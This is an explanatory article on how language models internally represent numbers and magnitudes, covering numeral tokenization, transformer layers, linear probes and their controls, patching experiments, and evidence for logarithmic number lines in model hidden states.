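# How language models internally represent magnitudes and quantities

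## Numerals, numbers and the inside of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. Numbers enter and leave the model as written characters, just as words do. In between, the model turns the text into long lists of values, and these lists carry information about how large, how long or how late something is. Extracting this information and working out how the model uses it are part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a model computes its behaviour.

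This research requires access to a model's internals, so most of it uses models whose weights (the values set by training) are published, typically models with 7 to 9 billion weights. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), for example, examines the internals of seven open models of about that size, but only the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because its internals are not accessible. Most researchers also lack internal access to the strongest models of late 2026, so findings from small open models may or may not apply to those models.

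### What "580" can mean

A number is abstract, and a numeral is a way of writing it down. "580" and "5.8 × 10²" are two numerals for the same number. Magnitude is how large something is, whatever the notation. For a plain positive number, number and magnitude are nearly the same idea, but a phrase like "nearly six hundred" conveys a rough magnitude without specifying a number, since it could describe 580 or 590. Researchers often measure magnitude on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal ratios. The base-2 logarithm of 580 is about 9.18, and doubling the number to 1,160 adds exactly 1 to the logarithm.

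"580 metres" is a quantity with a unit, and its size depends on both the number and the unit. Yuchi and colleagues point out that 5 miles is more than 50 metres even though 5 is less than 50, and that 50 metres and 50 kilograms cannot be ordered by size. Their experiments left out units.

Sometimes a string of digits doesn't represent a quantity. "911" may be a count or a phone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar two integers between 0 and 999 are. The numbers 199 and 200 are adjacent but share no digits, while 100 and 200 are further apart but differ by only one character. The ratings reflected both numerical closeness and similarity of spelling. Explicitly marking the digits as an integer weakened the influence of spelling but didn't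 remove it. The models date from 2024, but the ambiguity is in the text itself, so any model that learns from text has to deal with it.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a numeral

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which the model handles as single units. The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text. This works well enough for words but splits numerals inconsistently. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) note that under such a scheme 710 may get its own token while 711 doesn't, and they show that the tokenizer of GPT-3 (2020) cut four-digit numerals in several different ways.

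Many developers have since adopted one of two more regular rules. Some give every digit its own token. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as models that do this, and *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gemma 3 also does, splitting the year 2034 into four tokens. Other developers give every string of one, two or three digits its own token. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 use this rule, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight GPT models do too.

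| Text | One token per digit | Blocks of up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 5 · 8 · 0 | 580 |
| 2034 | 2 · 0 · 3 · 4 | 203 · 4 |
| 8302080 | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | 830 · 208 · 0 |
| 8,302,080 | 8 · , · 3 · 0 · 2 · , · 0 · 8 · 0 | 8 · , · 302 · , · 080 |

In the third row, the blocks don't line up with thousands and millions, because the block rule works from left to right and leaves the remainder at the end, as *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes. Adding commas lines them up. Singh and Strouse tested this on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with sums of two numbers of seven to nine digits. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Replacing the comma with a "#" made little difference, which suggests that the position of the cuts mattered more than the punctuation. Results for newer models are more mixed. *The Effect of Scripts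 and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that some did at least as well with one formatted version as with plain digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly with formatted numbers.

Tokenization also complicates the study of hidden states. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama 3. In a model that tokenizes numbers digit by digit, a larger number often takes more tokens, so an experiment has to separate the effects of magnitude from those of token count.

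### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all these models are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of similar layers. The prompt "The maximum of 12 and 4 is" is adapted from the test sentences of *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Leaving spaces aside, that model's tokenizer splits the prompt into eight tokens: The · maximum · of · 1 · 2 · and · 4 · is.

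The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 3,584 values, called the token's hidden state. At this point the hidden state depends only on the token, so the "4" here starts out the same as the "4" in "4 June". The hidden states then pass through 28 layers, each with two parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has 28 attention heads that work in parallel. At every token, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys at that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. So at "2" a head can bring over information from "1", and at "is" it can bring over information from "2" and "4". It can't use later tokens, a restriction researchers call causal attention.

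The other part, a feed-forward network usually called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time. In this model it expands the 3,584 values to 18,944 units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and reduces the result to 3,584 values again. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention carries information from "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", and the MLP then combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

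Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that the state at any layer equals the initial list plus everything the layers have added since (they set aside a rescaling step). Researchers can therefore take the sum apart to see what each head or MLP contributed.

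After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "1" has the highest probability, the program appends it to the text and runs the model again to produce "2". Qwen2.5 therefore needs two passes to write 12, while Llama 3 can write it in one.

### Four tools for reading and testing

A list of 3,584 unlabelled values doesn't mean much to a person who looks at it. Researchers mostly rely on a handful of tools.

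A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict a property from hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each value in the state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: prediction = *w*·*h* + *b*. In a toy model with two values per state, the state might be (2, 7) after "200", (4, 1) after "400" and (6, 5) after "600". Training would find weights of 100 and 0 and a constant of 0. If the state after "500" is (5, 3), the probe returns 500, even though it wasn't trained on that numeral. Magnitude increases along the first axis in this example, but in a real model the direction can involve thousands of values. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

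R² scores such predictions. It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the true values are 100, 200 and 300 and the probe gives 110, 190 and 300. Its squared errors add up to 200. Guessing the mean, 200, every time would give 20,000, so R² is 1 − 200/20,000, or 0.99. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score. The same R² can correspond to very different errors, because it depends on how spread out the true values are. Bhatia and colleagues use R² for a linear readout of the years 1990 to 2024, and over that range a score of 0.99 means a typical error of about one year. Over the integers from 0 to 999, it means a typical error of about 29. The score also depends on the text. For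 Mistral 7B, Yuchi and colleagues got an R² above 0.998 for the logarithm of a number in sentences built from one template, but only 0.51 in real scientific papers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds, without labels, the direction in which a cloud of hidden states spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. If the states for 10, 20 and 30 are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), they lie on one line, and the first component captures all of the spread. States on a ring would need two components. PCA is useful for drawing a flat picture of a space with thousands of dimensions, but the direction of widest spread may reflect something other than magnitude, such as how many digits a numeral has. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most alternatives in a recent benchmark on detecting concepts.

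Patching, unlike the other tools, changes the model's hidden states. A researcher runs the model on "The maximum of 37 and 4 is" and saves its hidden states, then runs it on "The maximum of 12 and 4 is" but, at some layer, replaces the state at the "2" with the saved state from the "7". If the model now writes 37, the copied state carried information about the first number that later layers use. The size of the effect is the change in some output measure. For example, if the probability of "1" as the next token falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the effect is 0.85. If nothing changes, the state may still carry information that the model uses, because the same information may also reach the output by another route, such as from the untouched "1".

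### What the state at one token can hold

Tokenization limits where in the text a model can represent a number's magnitude. In Llama 3, "580" is one token, so its hidden state can reflect the whole number from the first layer on. In Qwen2.5, each digit is a separate token, and the state at "5" is the same for 5, 58 and 580 because attention can't reach the digits to the right. The whole number is first available at the "0", though even there the state can't determine whether another digit follows. This is why *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* and Yuchi and colleagues both take their readings at a numeral's last token.

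For that to work, the model has to join the pieces. The clearest evidence of how it does this comes from words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token, giving pairs such as po·or and err·or. The last piece is the same, so any difference at that position must come from the earlier one. They copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the run on po·or into the run on err·or. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final state an average of 53% of the way towards the other word. For pairs that share the first piece instead, such as fo·lder and fo·od, copying the attention output moved the state only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP's output in the same layer moved it 53%. So attention brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece. Twelve models showed the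 same pattern. Digits seem likely to join in a similar way, but the experiment didn't include any.

Tokenization matters for the answer as well as the question. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) contrasts Llama 3, which must compute all of 578 in one pass to answer 347 + 231, with Gemma 2, which can produce one digit and compute the rest later. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested how this difference affects hidden states. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer independently. They also wrote every number backwards, units first, so that no answer digit depends on a later one. Then they trained probes on the hidden state at "=". The tokenization of the question made little difference to the results. In models that answer digit by digit, probes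 could recover the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed close to chance. In models that answer with a single token, probes could recover all three digits by the last layer.

When the digits are in their usual order, a carry from the right can change the first digit, and the digit-by-digit models did compute somewhat ahead. A probe's accuracy on the second answer digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 (chance is 0.10) in these models, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in the version that reads whole numbers but answers in digits. These are tiny models built for one task, so the exact figures won't transfer to a commercial model, but the reasoning probably will. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the model may not represent a quantity that it doesn't need for that prediction.

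Research on internal quantities has to separate three questions. The first is whether a hidden state encodes a number such as 580, and how precisely someone can recover it. The second is whether the model uses that value, so that changing it changes the output to match. The third is whether the internal value agrees with the model's answer. The two can differ. Some of the open models that Yuchi and colleagues tested often gave the wrong answer when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, while a probe on their hidden states usually got such comparisons right.

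## What a probe shows about a quantity, and what it does not

Much of the evidence that language models encode how large a number is comes from linear probes. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) decoded magnitudes up to 1,000 from word embeddings, the fixed lists of values that earlier systems assigned to words. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) probed the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Newer models have since replaced these, but researchers still use the method.

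### The regression probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. They ran every question through the model and saved the hidden states at all layers. To probe the first number at one layer, they stacked the states at its last digit into a table *H*, with one row per question and one column per value in the state. The linear probe predicts the base-2 logarithm of the first number, *x*, as *h*·*w* + *b*, where *h* is the row for that question.

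Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = sum over questions of (log₂ *x* − *h*·*w* − *b*)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which a probe could otherwise use to fit chance patterns in the training examples. Linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression, and λ, here 0.1, sets the penalty's strength. The logarithm is there because the raw numbers run from 10 to nearly 10 billion, so without it the ten-digit numbers would make up almost all of the squared error.

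Suppose the number is 580, whose base-2 logarithm is 9.18, and the probe returns 9.28. The probe's estimate is then 2^9.28, or about 622, which is 7.2% too high. An error of *e* log units multiplies the number by 2^*e*, so an error of 0.1 is 7.2% whether the number is 58 or 5.8 million. An error of 0.014 is about 1%, and an error of 1 is a factor of two. The 19% median error that Yuchi and colleagues report for Mistral 7B on scientific papers is about 0.25 log units.

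The probe's score has to come from questions it hasn't seen. Zhu, Dai and Sui used 80% of their questions for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The validation questions are for decisions such as which layer to use. Yuchi and colleagues, for example, trained a probe at every layer, picked the probe with the best validation R², and only then scored it on test data.

Picking the layer by its test score would favor layers that scored well by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports results for probes that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. Their score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the training labels were shuffled, leaving nothing real to learn, the probes averaged 0.488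 over all layers, but the highest-scoring layer reached 0.622 by chance.

### A high R² with an imprecise reading

Zhu and colleagues found that their probes had a high R² at every layer, including the first, but fewer than half of the predictions at each layer were within 1% of the true number.

Both results can hold because the numbers are so spread out. Across numbers of two to ten digits, nearly all of the variation in log₂ *x* is between numbers of different lengths. A probe that could detect only how many digits a numeral has would therefore get an R² of about 0.99, even though its estimates would typically be off by a factor of 1.8. Something like this seems to happen in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where the probe gave similar readings for numbers of the same length. The readings followed the true values closely by layer 10, then became noisier again in late layers.

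Zhu and colleagues tested whether the probes detected more than the length of the numbers. For each question, they generated a random number with as many digits as the two real ones and trained probes to predict it. Such a probe can use the hidden states to predict the random number's length but not its digits. The probes for the real numbers had consistently smaller errors, so the hidden states encoded more than length.

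The form of the probes may also have limited their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe, found no clear gain and concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, instead used a probe built from sine and cosine waves. For most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, it recovered the exact integer from 0 to 999 almost every time and beat the linear probe. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Kadlčík and colleagues read each token's initial list of values, in models that store each of these integers as a single token. Still, their result suggests that a probe can read a number poorly even when the model represents it accurately.

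### Readable but unused

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the models use the information that probes can recover. The clearest example is the sum 5678 + 1234 in Mistral 7B. At the third digit, a probe can recover the number so far, 567. They replaced the layer 8 state at that digit with the state from a run in which the first number was 9999, so the number so far was 999. If the model added using the number so far, the answer should have risen by thousands. Instead, it went from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had changed to a 9. A probe could also recover the first number at the words that followed it, but replacing the states at those words had almost no effect on the answer.

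Another intervention did work. It used the probe's weights for the answer as a direction and added a step along it to the states at the end of the prompt and at each new token. Applied to layers 14 to 19, this made the answer larger in 73% of trials, well above a baseline that only lengthened the existing state vectors. Any larger answer counted as a success, though, including one case where the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. The result therefore shows that the direction influences how large the answer is, but not that the model reads an exact value from it.

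### How prominent the quantity is

A good probe score also doesn't mean that magnitude makes up much of the representation. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, tested text-embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. These models turn text into a single list of values, mostly for search, so the results may not carry over to the hidden states of a chat model. For random decimals between 0 and 1, a linear model recovered the number with an R² of at least 0.95. If the lists had varied along a straight line and only with the number, the first principal component would have captured all of their variance. It captured at most 40%, and for Google's model between 3% and 20%.

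When positive and negative integers were mixed, the first component mostly separated the two signs, and the second tracked size. The longer version of the paper, *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2025), reports some mixed-sign cases in which the first component captured more than 40% of the variance, with a maximum of 55%.

Davies and colleagues describe the remaining variation in the representation as noise. That seems too strong, because some of it may be useful information about spelling or length. A probe can still find a direction that accounts for a small part of the variation and ignore the rest, so R² measures how well a quantity can be extracted, not how much of the representation is devoted to it.

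### Shortcuts and how to rule them out

A probe with enough weights can fit its training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. If each hidden state had only two values, the probe would have three numbers to adjust, a weight for each value and a constant, and could normally fit any three examples. Real hidden states have thousands of values, so a probe may be able to fit thousands of examples in the same way. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe with 107,520 inputs that looks for malicious instructions planted in what a computer-using AI agent sees. When trained on shuffled labels, the probe still separated its training examples perfectly, but it scored 0.492 on test examples with their real labels, no better than guessing.

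Shuffled labels are a good check on the fitting procedure, but they can't show whether a probe relies on a correlated concept. If a probe for magnitude actually uses length, shuffling breaks the labels' link to length too, so the probe fails just as one that used magnitude would. Detecting this requires a control that preserves the suspected shortcut, as the random numbers of matching length did.

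*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the general method. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only succeed by memorising words. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, fell from 26.0 points to 4.5 because the network's extra flexibility went almost entirely into memorising.

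For quantities, the comparison is between errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the target values, trains a control probe on them, and repeats this ten times to get an average control error. The score is then

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

If the probe misses by 0.1 log units on average and the control by 2, the error reduction is 0.95.

A control can also test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patches hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trains probes to predict which states will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform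 this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

A probe trained on a single sentence template or notation may also depend on features that exist only in that format. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral 7B on plain numerals and tested it on scientific notation, R² fell to 0.56, and in the other direction it fell to 0.34. The remedy is to test the probe on formats absent from its training data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle outside arithmetic by leaving entire types of scenario out of the probe's training.

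### Number sequences in Llama 3.1 8B

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, combined probes, controls and patching. They gave the model 29 numbers and asked for the thirtieth. The steps between numbers look random at first and then repeat in the same order. For example, one sequence contains 411, 417, 409, where the steps are +6 and −8, and ends with 444, 450. The last step is +6 again, so the next is −8 and the answer is 442.

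The model's R² of 0.996 on this task mostly reflects that consecutive numbers are close together. Its average error was 4.3, compared with about 5 for repeating the last number, since the steps are between −9 and 9.

The probes tested for the required step (−8 in the example) at token 27, where it first occurs, and for the last number in the sequence at token 57. From about layer 7, the probe for the step had an R² above 0.8. The control probes for the step scored below zero.

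A negative score on these controls is weak evidence that the information is missing. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 4,500 examples by ordinary least squares, and a fit with almost as many weights as examples magnifies noise. For roughly normal data, the standard formula gives a squared test error about 11 times that of the best linear probe. A quantity that the best probe could predict with an R² of 0.9 would then score about −0.1. The same noise makes the real probe's 0.8 more impressive.

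It's also unclear what the controls were. According to the text, they used hidden states from the wrong position (token 57 for the step and token 27 for the last number), but according to the caption of the results chart, they used shuffled labels. Only a wrong-position control can show that the information is stored in a particular place. For the last number, the caption seems more likely to be right, because the number at token 27 is usually close to the one fifteen steps later, so a wrong-position probe should have done fairly well.

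The patching experiment is stronger evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of only 100s and copied in states from a real sequence, one position at a time. They also copied the final token's queries so that the model would attend to the right place. Copying the state at token 27 raised the probability of 100 plus the stored step, which would be 92 in the example, and the effect appeared from about layer 14. They used 100 sequences, all of which the model had predicted exactly, so the result describes how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often it does.

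### Four claims about one concept

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, argue that a probe's accuracy does not distinguish between four claims that need separate tests. Their running example is 23 × 17 = 391. The answer's units digit, 1, comes from 3 × 7 = 21, which also determines the carry, 2. A probe trained to find the 1 could therefore succeed by reading the 21. The table gives each claim, its test and the outcome for the units digit.

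| Claim | Test | Units digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability: the hidden states carry the concept | Average states for different values differ more than they do with shuffled values | Passes in all three models |
| Shape: the states form a particular curve or surface | A named shape fits clearly better than a smooth curve | A helix of changing radius in GPT-J and Llama, a torus in Pythia |
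| Ownership: the shape belongs to this concept | The shape's advantage over the smooth curve grows after removing the directions of related concepts | Fails every time |
| Causal use: the output depends on the shape | Averaging out the shape's directions affects the answer's score more than averaging out random directions | Passes on average in GPT-J and Pythia, but not in Llama |

The experiments tested GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums and products of numbers from 0 to 99, using only problems that the model got right and only the hidden state at the "=" sign. Each verdict applies to one cell, which is a combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing setting. The three preprocessing settings leave the states unaltered, remove the direction that favours the answer token, or rescale all states to the same length. For example, one cell covers the units digit of the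 answer in GPT-J's unaltered layer 14 states on multiplication problems. Three models, five layers and 108 concepts across the two tasks give 1,620 cells per setting.

With unaltered states, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) were decodable. Of the other 175, 155 had too little data to test and 20 failed. Almost every concept passes this test, so it is little help in identifying which ones the model computes with. Most pairs of concepts also shared directions more than expected by chance.

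Ownership was much rarer. Kumar and colleagues pooled the three settings and counted the 1,330 cells whose shape had enough support and whose related concepts had been listed in advance. In 1,077 of these cells (81%), the concept inherited its shape from related concepts, and in the other 253 (19%), it owned its shape. The 89% and the 81% therefore refer to different sets of cells.

The share of inherited shapes is high partly because of the rule used to classify them. The units digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the two units digits, so its average states are mixtures of that product's average states. The arithmetic therefore predicts that its shape will be classified as inherited. A shape also counts as inherited if removing the related concepts weakens its advantage only slightly. This removal can take away directions that belong to the concept itself, making an owned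 shape look inherited, while omitting a related concept from the list can make an inherited shape look owned. Ownership also did not predict whether the model used a shape, since 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones passed the causal test.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. Kumar and colleagues call this count conservative because a cell has to clear the threshold at every stage. To pass all four, a cell needed the strictest grade of evidence for its shape, so the 911 cells with only the second grade failed regardless of their ownership or causal results. The count also depends on which related concepts were on the lists. The 46 cells aren't independent findings, since the same concept at the same layer can pass under more than one setting. They come from 26 distinct combinations of model, task, layer and concept.

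One of the 46 is the sum of the two tens digits in an addition problem (3 for 23 + 17), at layer 20 of GPT-J. Removing the directions for the separate tens digits strengthened the evidence for the sum's shape, so the model appears to represent the sum separately from the digits. Averaging out the shape's directions lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 35.5 percentage points.

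## How numbers are spaced along an internal number line

A probe can recover 580 from a hidden state without showing how far that state is from the states for 58 or 5,800. These distances matter because later layers can more easily separate numbers whose states are far apart. Psychologists have long proposed that people place numbers on a mental line where large numbers are closer together than small ones, and several researchers have looked for a similar line in language models.

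### Three ways to space 1, 10, 100 and 1000

On a linear number line, the distance between two numbers is proportional to their difference. If the line from 1 to 1000 were a metre long, 10 would be about 9 millimetres from the start and 100 about 10 centimetres from it. On a logarithmic line, distance depends on the ratio between the numbers, so on a line of the same length, 1, 10, 100 and 1000 would each be a third of a metre from the next.

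A model could also arrange numerals by spelling. The usual measure of how much two spellings differ is Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other.

| Pair | Difference | Difference in log₁₀ | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
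| 100 and 1000 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 999 and 1000 | 1 | 0.0004 | 4 |

For any two powers of ten, the difference between their base-10 logarithms equals the edit distance between their numerals. An experiment that relies on powers of ten therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that compresses large numbers from one that just registers how long the numerals are. Pairs like 999 and 1000 can be used to distinguish them, because the two numbers are close in value but their numerals differ in length.

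The logarithmic candidate comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed share of the starting quantity:

Δ*S* / *S* = *k*

The constant *k* is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can barely tell 10 from 12, 100 from 120 and 1000 from 1200. The numbers in each pair are about 0.08 apart in log₁₀, so a logarithmic line with the same amount of blur everywhere produces Weber's law. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives 0.10 to 0.25 as the range of human Weber fractions for numbers.

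### Magnitude mixed with spelling

The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected from six models can be compared with all three candidates. Their logarithmic measure is

distance = 1 − exp(−|ln *x* − ln *y*|)

which, apart from a tiny adjustment for zero, is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. So 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart, and so are 400 and 800. On average, this measure alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. With plain difference in place of the logarithmic measure, the combined figure fell to 57%. Magnitude therefore did most of the work, and it fitted better when compressed, but spelling added about 12 percentage points that magnitude couldn't explain.

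Spelling mattered more in unfamiliar notation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the logarithmic measure explained 78% of the variance for ordinary decimal numerals, and edit distance explained 11%. When the same numbers appeared in base 4, which uses only the digits 0 to 3, the logarithmic measure explained 34% and edit distance 37%.

The mixture also shows up inside Llama 3.1 8B. Marjieh and colleagues trained a linear probe on the state at the end of the prompt to predict the logarithmic distance between the two numbers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance, but also 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance is unavoidable, since numbers of similar size often share digits.

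The mixture can cause mistakes. One prompt asked for a test tube with a concentration close to 785 parts per million and offered 685 or 791. On problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B picked the number that looked similar but was further away 37% of the time, rising to 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time in both versions.

### Measuring the gaps between powers of ten

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, directly measured how numbers are spaced in a model's hidden states. They took numbers from 1 to 20 and from clusters around larger powers of ten, and put each into a prompt that repeats numbers, such as "5=5, 98=98, 1003=1003, 12=". They read the hidden state at the last "=" and kept only the numbers that the model then repeated correctly. They then used PCA to reduce each state to a position on a line.

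The study scored the line in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures whether the numbers are in the right order, with 1 for perfect order. A scaling index, β, is the factor by which the gap between neighbouring clusters changes at each tenfold step up in size. If the numbers are evenly spaced, each gap is ten times the previous one, so β is 10. If the spacing is logarithmic, the gaps are equal and β is 1. A value below 1 means the line is compressed more strongly than a logarithmic one.

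As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings of the same token lengths as the numerals. The table shows both results for the layer where the line captured the most variance.

| Model | ρ, numbers | β, numbers | ρ, letters | β, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
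| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Five of the six models put the numbers in nearly the right order, and their β values were far closer to 1 than to 10. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, ordered them poorly, so its β doesn't mean much.

In Pythia, meaningless letter strings, used as a control, produced almost the same order and compression as numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that the line captured more of the variance for numbers (31%) than for letters (16%), but length could still account for much of the compression. Experiments built around powers of ten have this weakness because larger powers also have more digits.

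They also asked two Llama models when celebrities were born and how many people live in various places, then read the models' internal state at the question mark. They used partial least squares (PLS), which, unlike PCA, uses the true values to find the line. For birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, ρ was 0.84 and β was 0.50, which they interpret as strong compression. In Llama 3.2 1B, ρ was only 0.03. For populations, ρ was about 0.6 in both models, too low for β to be reliable.

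The birth-year result is weak evidence for logarithmic spacing because a logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range of years. For four equal spans between 1800 and 2000, logarithmic spacing would give a β of about 0.97. A value of 0.50 must have another cause, such as the spread of birth years in the sample or less distinct states for some periods.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, ran a cleaner test using every number from 1 to 100. They gave "The number is *n*." to the language components of several image-and-text models and applied PCA at layer 12. In four Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion weights, a logarithmic curve fitted the first principal component with an R² of 0.93 to 0.95, against 0.70 to 0.76 for a straight line. In Vicuna 7B, an older model, the numbers were barely ordered along this component, so neither fitted well (0.29 and 0.21). A straight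 line fitted better in the text component of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to captions.

### Comparing every pair of numbers

PCA discards everything outside its first component. Cacioli instead used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares whole tables of distances. The researcher measures the distance between the hidden states for every pair of numbers, computes the distances a theory predicts for the same pairs, and checks whether the two tables rank the pairs similarly. For example, 10 is closer to 1 than to 20 on an evenly spaced line, but closer to 20 on a logarithmic line.

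The main experiment tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1000. Cacioli put each number in five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", averaged the five resulting states, and computed the distances between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers. The experiment also covered 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

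The 325 distances come from only 26 numbers, so they aren't independent. A Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the numbers' labels, here 10,000 times, and counting how often a shuffled table matches the theory as well as the original does.

Cacioli tested three kinds of quantity in two models, using the 16 layers in the second half of each. Logarithmic spacing fit better than even spacing in all 96 combinations, whether Cacioli measured distance by the angle between states or by the straight line between them. For numbers in Llama's best layers, logarithmic distance explained 83% to 88% of the variance, while plain difference explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fit better in every layer tested of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which Cacioli added later, though the fit was looser.

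The 96 cells provide far fewer than 96 independent confirmations, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. The result is stronger evidence against even spacing than for logarithmic spacing. Cacioli acknowledges that other smooth compressions would produce similar correlations. For durations, a power curve fitted better than the logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's.

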